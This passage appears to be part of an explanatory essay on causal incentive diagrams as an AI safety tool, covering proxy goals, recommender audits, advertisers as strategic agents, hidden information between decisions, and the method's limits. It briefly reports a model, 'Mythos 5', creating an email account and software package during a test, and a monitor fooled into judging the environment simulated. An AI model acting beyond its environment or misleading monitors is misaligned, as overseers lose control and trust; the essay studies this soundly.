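Uncertainty about the agent's goal further widens the range of possibilities. In a medical example, the agent's preference for one treatment over another is a number between −1 and 1. If the goal is known, the records show that this number is at least −0.4. If the agent instead pursues a proxy that indicates health in at least 90% of the cases where the intended measure does, the bound falls to −0.64. If the relationship between the proxy and the intended measure is unknown, the bound falls to −1, so the records give no information about the preference.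 Even when the goal is known, some questions cannot be answered from behaviour, such as whether a system believes that its decision would have been just as good for the same person in a different demographic group.

If the auditor of the recommender knew that no hidden factor influenced both opinion and return visits, they could generalise from moderate users in the records to everyone else. The expected return rates would then be 0.7 for calm posts and 0.3 for polarising ones, so this causal knowledge would let the auditor rule out polarising posts.

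### Other agents and changing graphs

An ordinary diagram gives every part of the environment a fixed function, which is risky when the environment contains other strategic agents. Suppose polarising posts earn a platform 1 click and calm posts earn 2, and opinion has no effect on its revenue. A political advertiser then notices how strongly the platform's posts affect opinions and offers a payment worth two clicks for each extreme user. Calm posts are now worth $2+0.2=2.2$ clicks and polarising posts $1+1.6=2.6$. The new path from opinion to utility runs through the advertiser's decision. No earlier records could have shown it, because the advertiser made the offer in response to the platform's behaviour. Analysing the platform and the advertiser together would require a diagram with several agents, to which the single-agent definition of a control incentive does not apply.

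Problems with several decisions are hard to analyze even without competing agents. Carey's criteria rely partly on a test for whether an observation could be useful to a decision. For some diagrams in which later decisions lack information that earlier ones had, nobody has found a test that uses all the information in the graph. One obstacle is that decisions can carry hidden information. In Carey's example, two intermediate decisions jointly encode a bit that is meant to be hidden from a later decision, but the bit can be recovered at that decision by comparing the two. Removing an information link may therefore fail to make a system ignore a variable.

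Richens and Everitt note that adding new variables to an environment is not naturally an intervention on the old ones. Mythos 5, for example, created an email account and a software package during its test. An analyst could not have drawn these as separate nodes beforehand, but could have drawn one coarse node for everything outside the test environment. If no path leads to that node, the guarantee also covers things the agent would otherwise have created there.

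When analysts can list the ways an environment might change, they don't have to commit to one version. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents such changes as interventions on a causal model. Its planner keeps a joint belief about the current state and which version of the environment applies. A safety analyst could similarly check every plausible diagram for a path, and rely on its absence only if none of them contains it. This check would still miss a connection that all the diagrams omit, such as the one in Anthropic's tests.

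### The case for using it anyway

Causal incentive analysis needs no access to a system's internals. The designer has to know what the system can affect and what training rewards, and often knows both before training begins. Misgeneralisation and dishonest answers complicate any attempt to predict a trained system's behaviour, but the diagram can still expose a fault in the objective itself. It shows, for instance, that a penalty on a variable gives the agent a reason to control that variable, and that an approval score based on later outcomes restores the causal path that short-sighted training removed. The designer can find either fault on paper, whereas finding it by experiment requires training the system first.

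A missing causal path also gives an unusually strong guarantee, because even a highly skilled agent cannot act along a path that doesn't exist. A monitor may fail against an agent that learns to evade it. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. For variables that engineers can physically isolate, the strength of the guarantee is a good reason to use the diagram as a specification and test the isolation continually. The argument is much weaker for users' opinions, which a recommender cannot avoid affecting.

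In his own 2024 assessment, Carey counts the work a success at making safety problems more precise and showing how they relate, but claims only partial success in its use for designing safe systems, since few researchers had applied it in practical experiments. Most leading systems do not use explicit causal models, and the data needed to work out how users' preferences would evolve on their own can be expensive. A system redesigned to remove an incentive may also perform worse than the original. The graphical criteria show only whether an incentive is possible, while safety often depends on exactly how strongly one variable responds to another.

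He therefore advises researchers to start with a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts and then looking for applications. His work with Everitt on shutdown took this approach and arrived at conditions on behaviour. Another of his examples is getting AI systems to explain their decisions. Response incentives could identify which observations might affect an optimal decision, but researchers would still need to know how much each one mattered and whether the system could explain itself, even if it would benefit from doing so.

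This advice seems right for safety claims too. For the recommender, the platform would first set a limit on how many additional users may become extreme, then run a trial to test whether the trained system stays within it. The diagram would then help identify changes, such as a longer horizon or a new source of revenue, after which the platform should repeat the trial.
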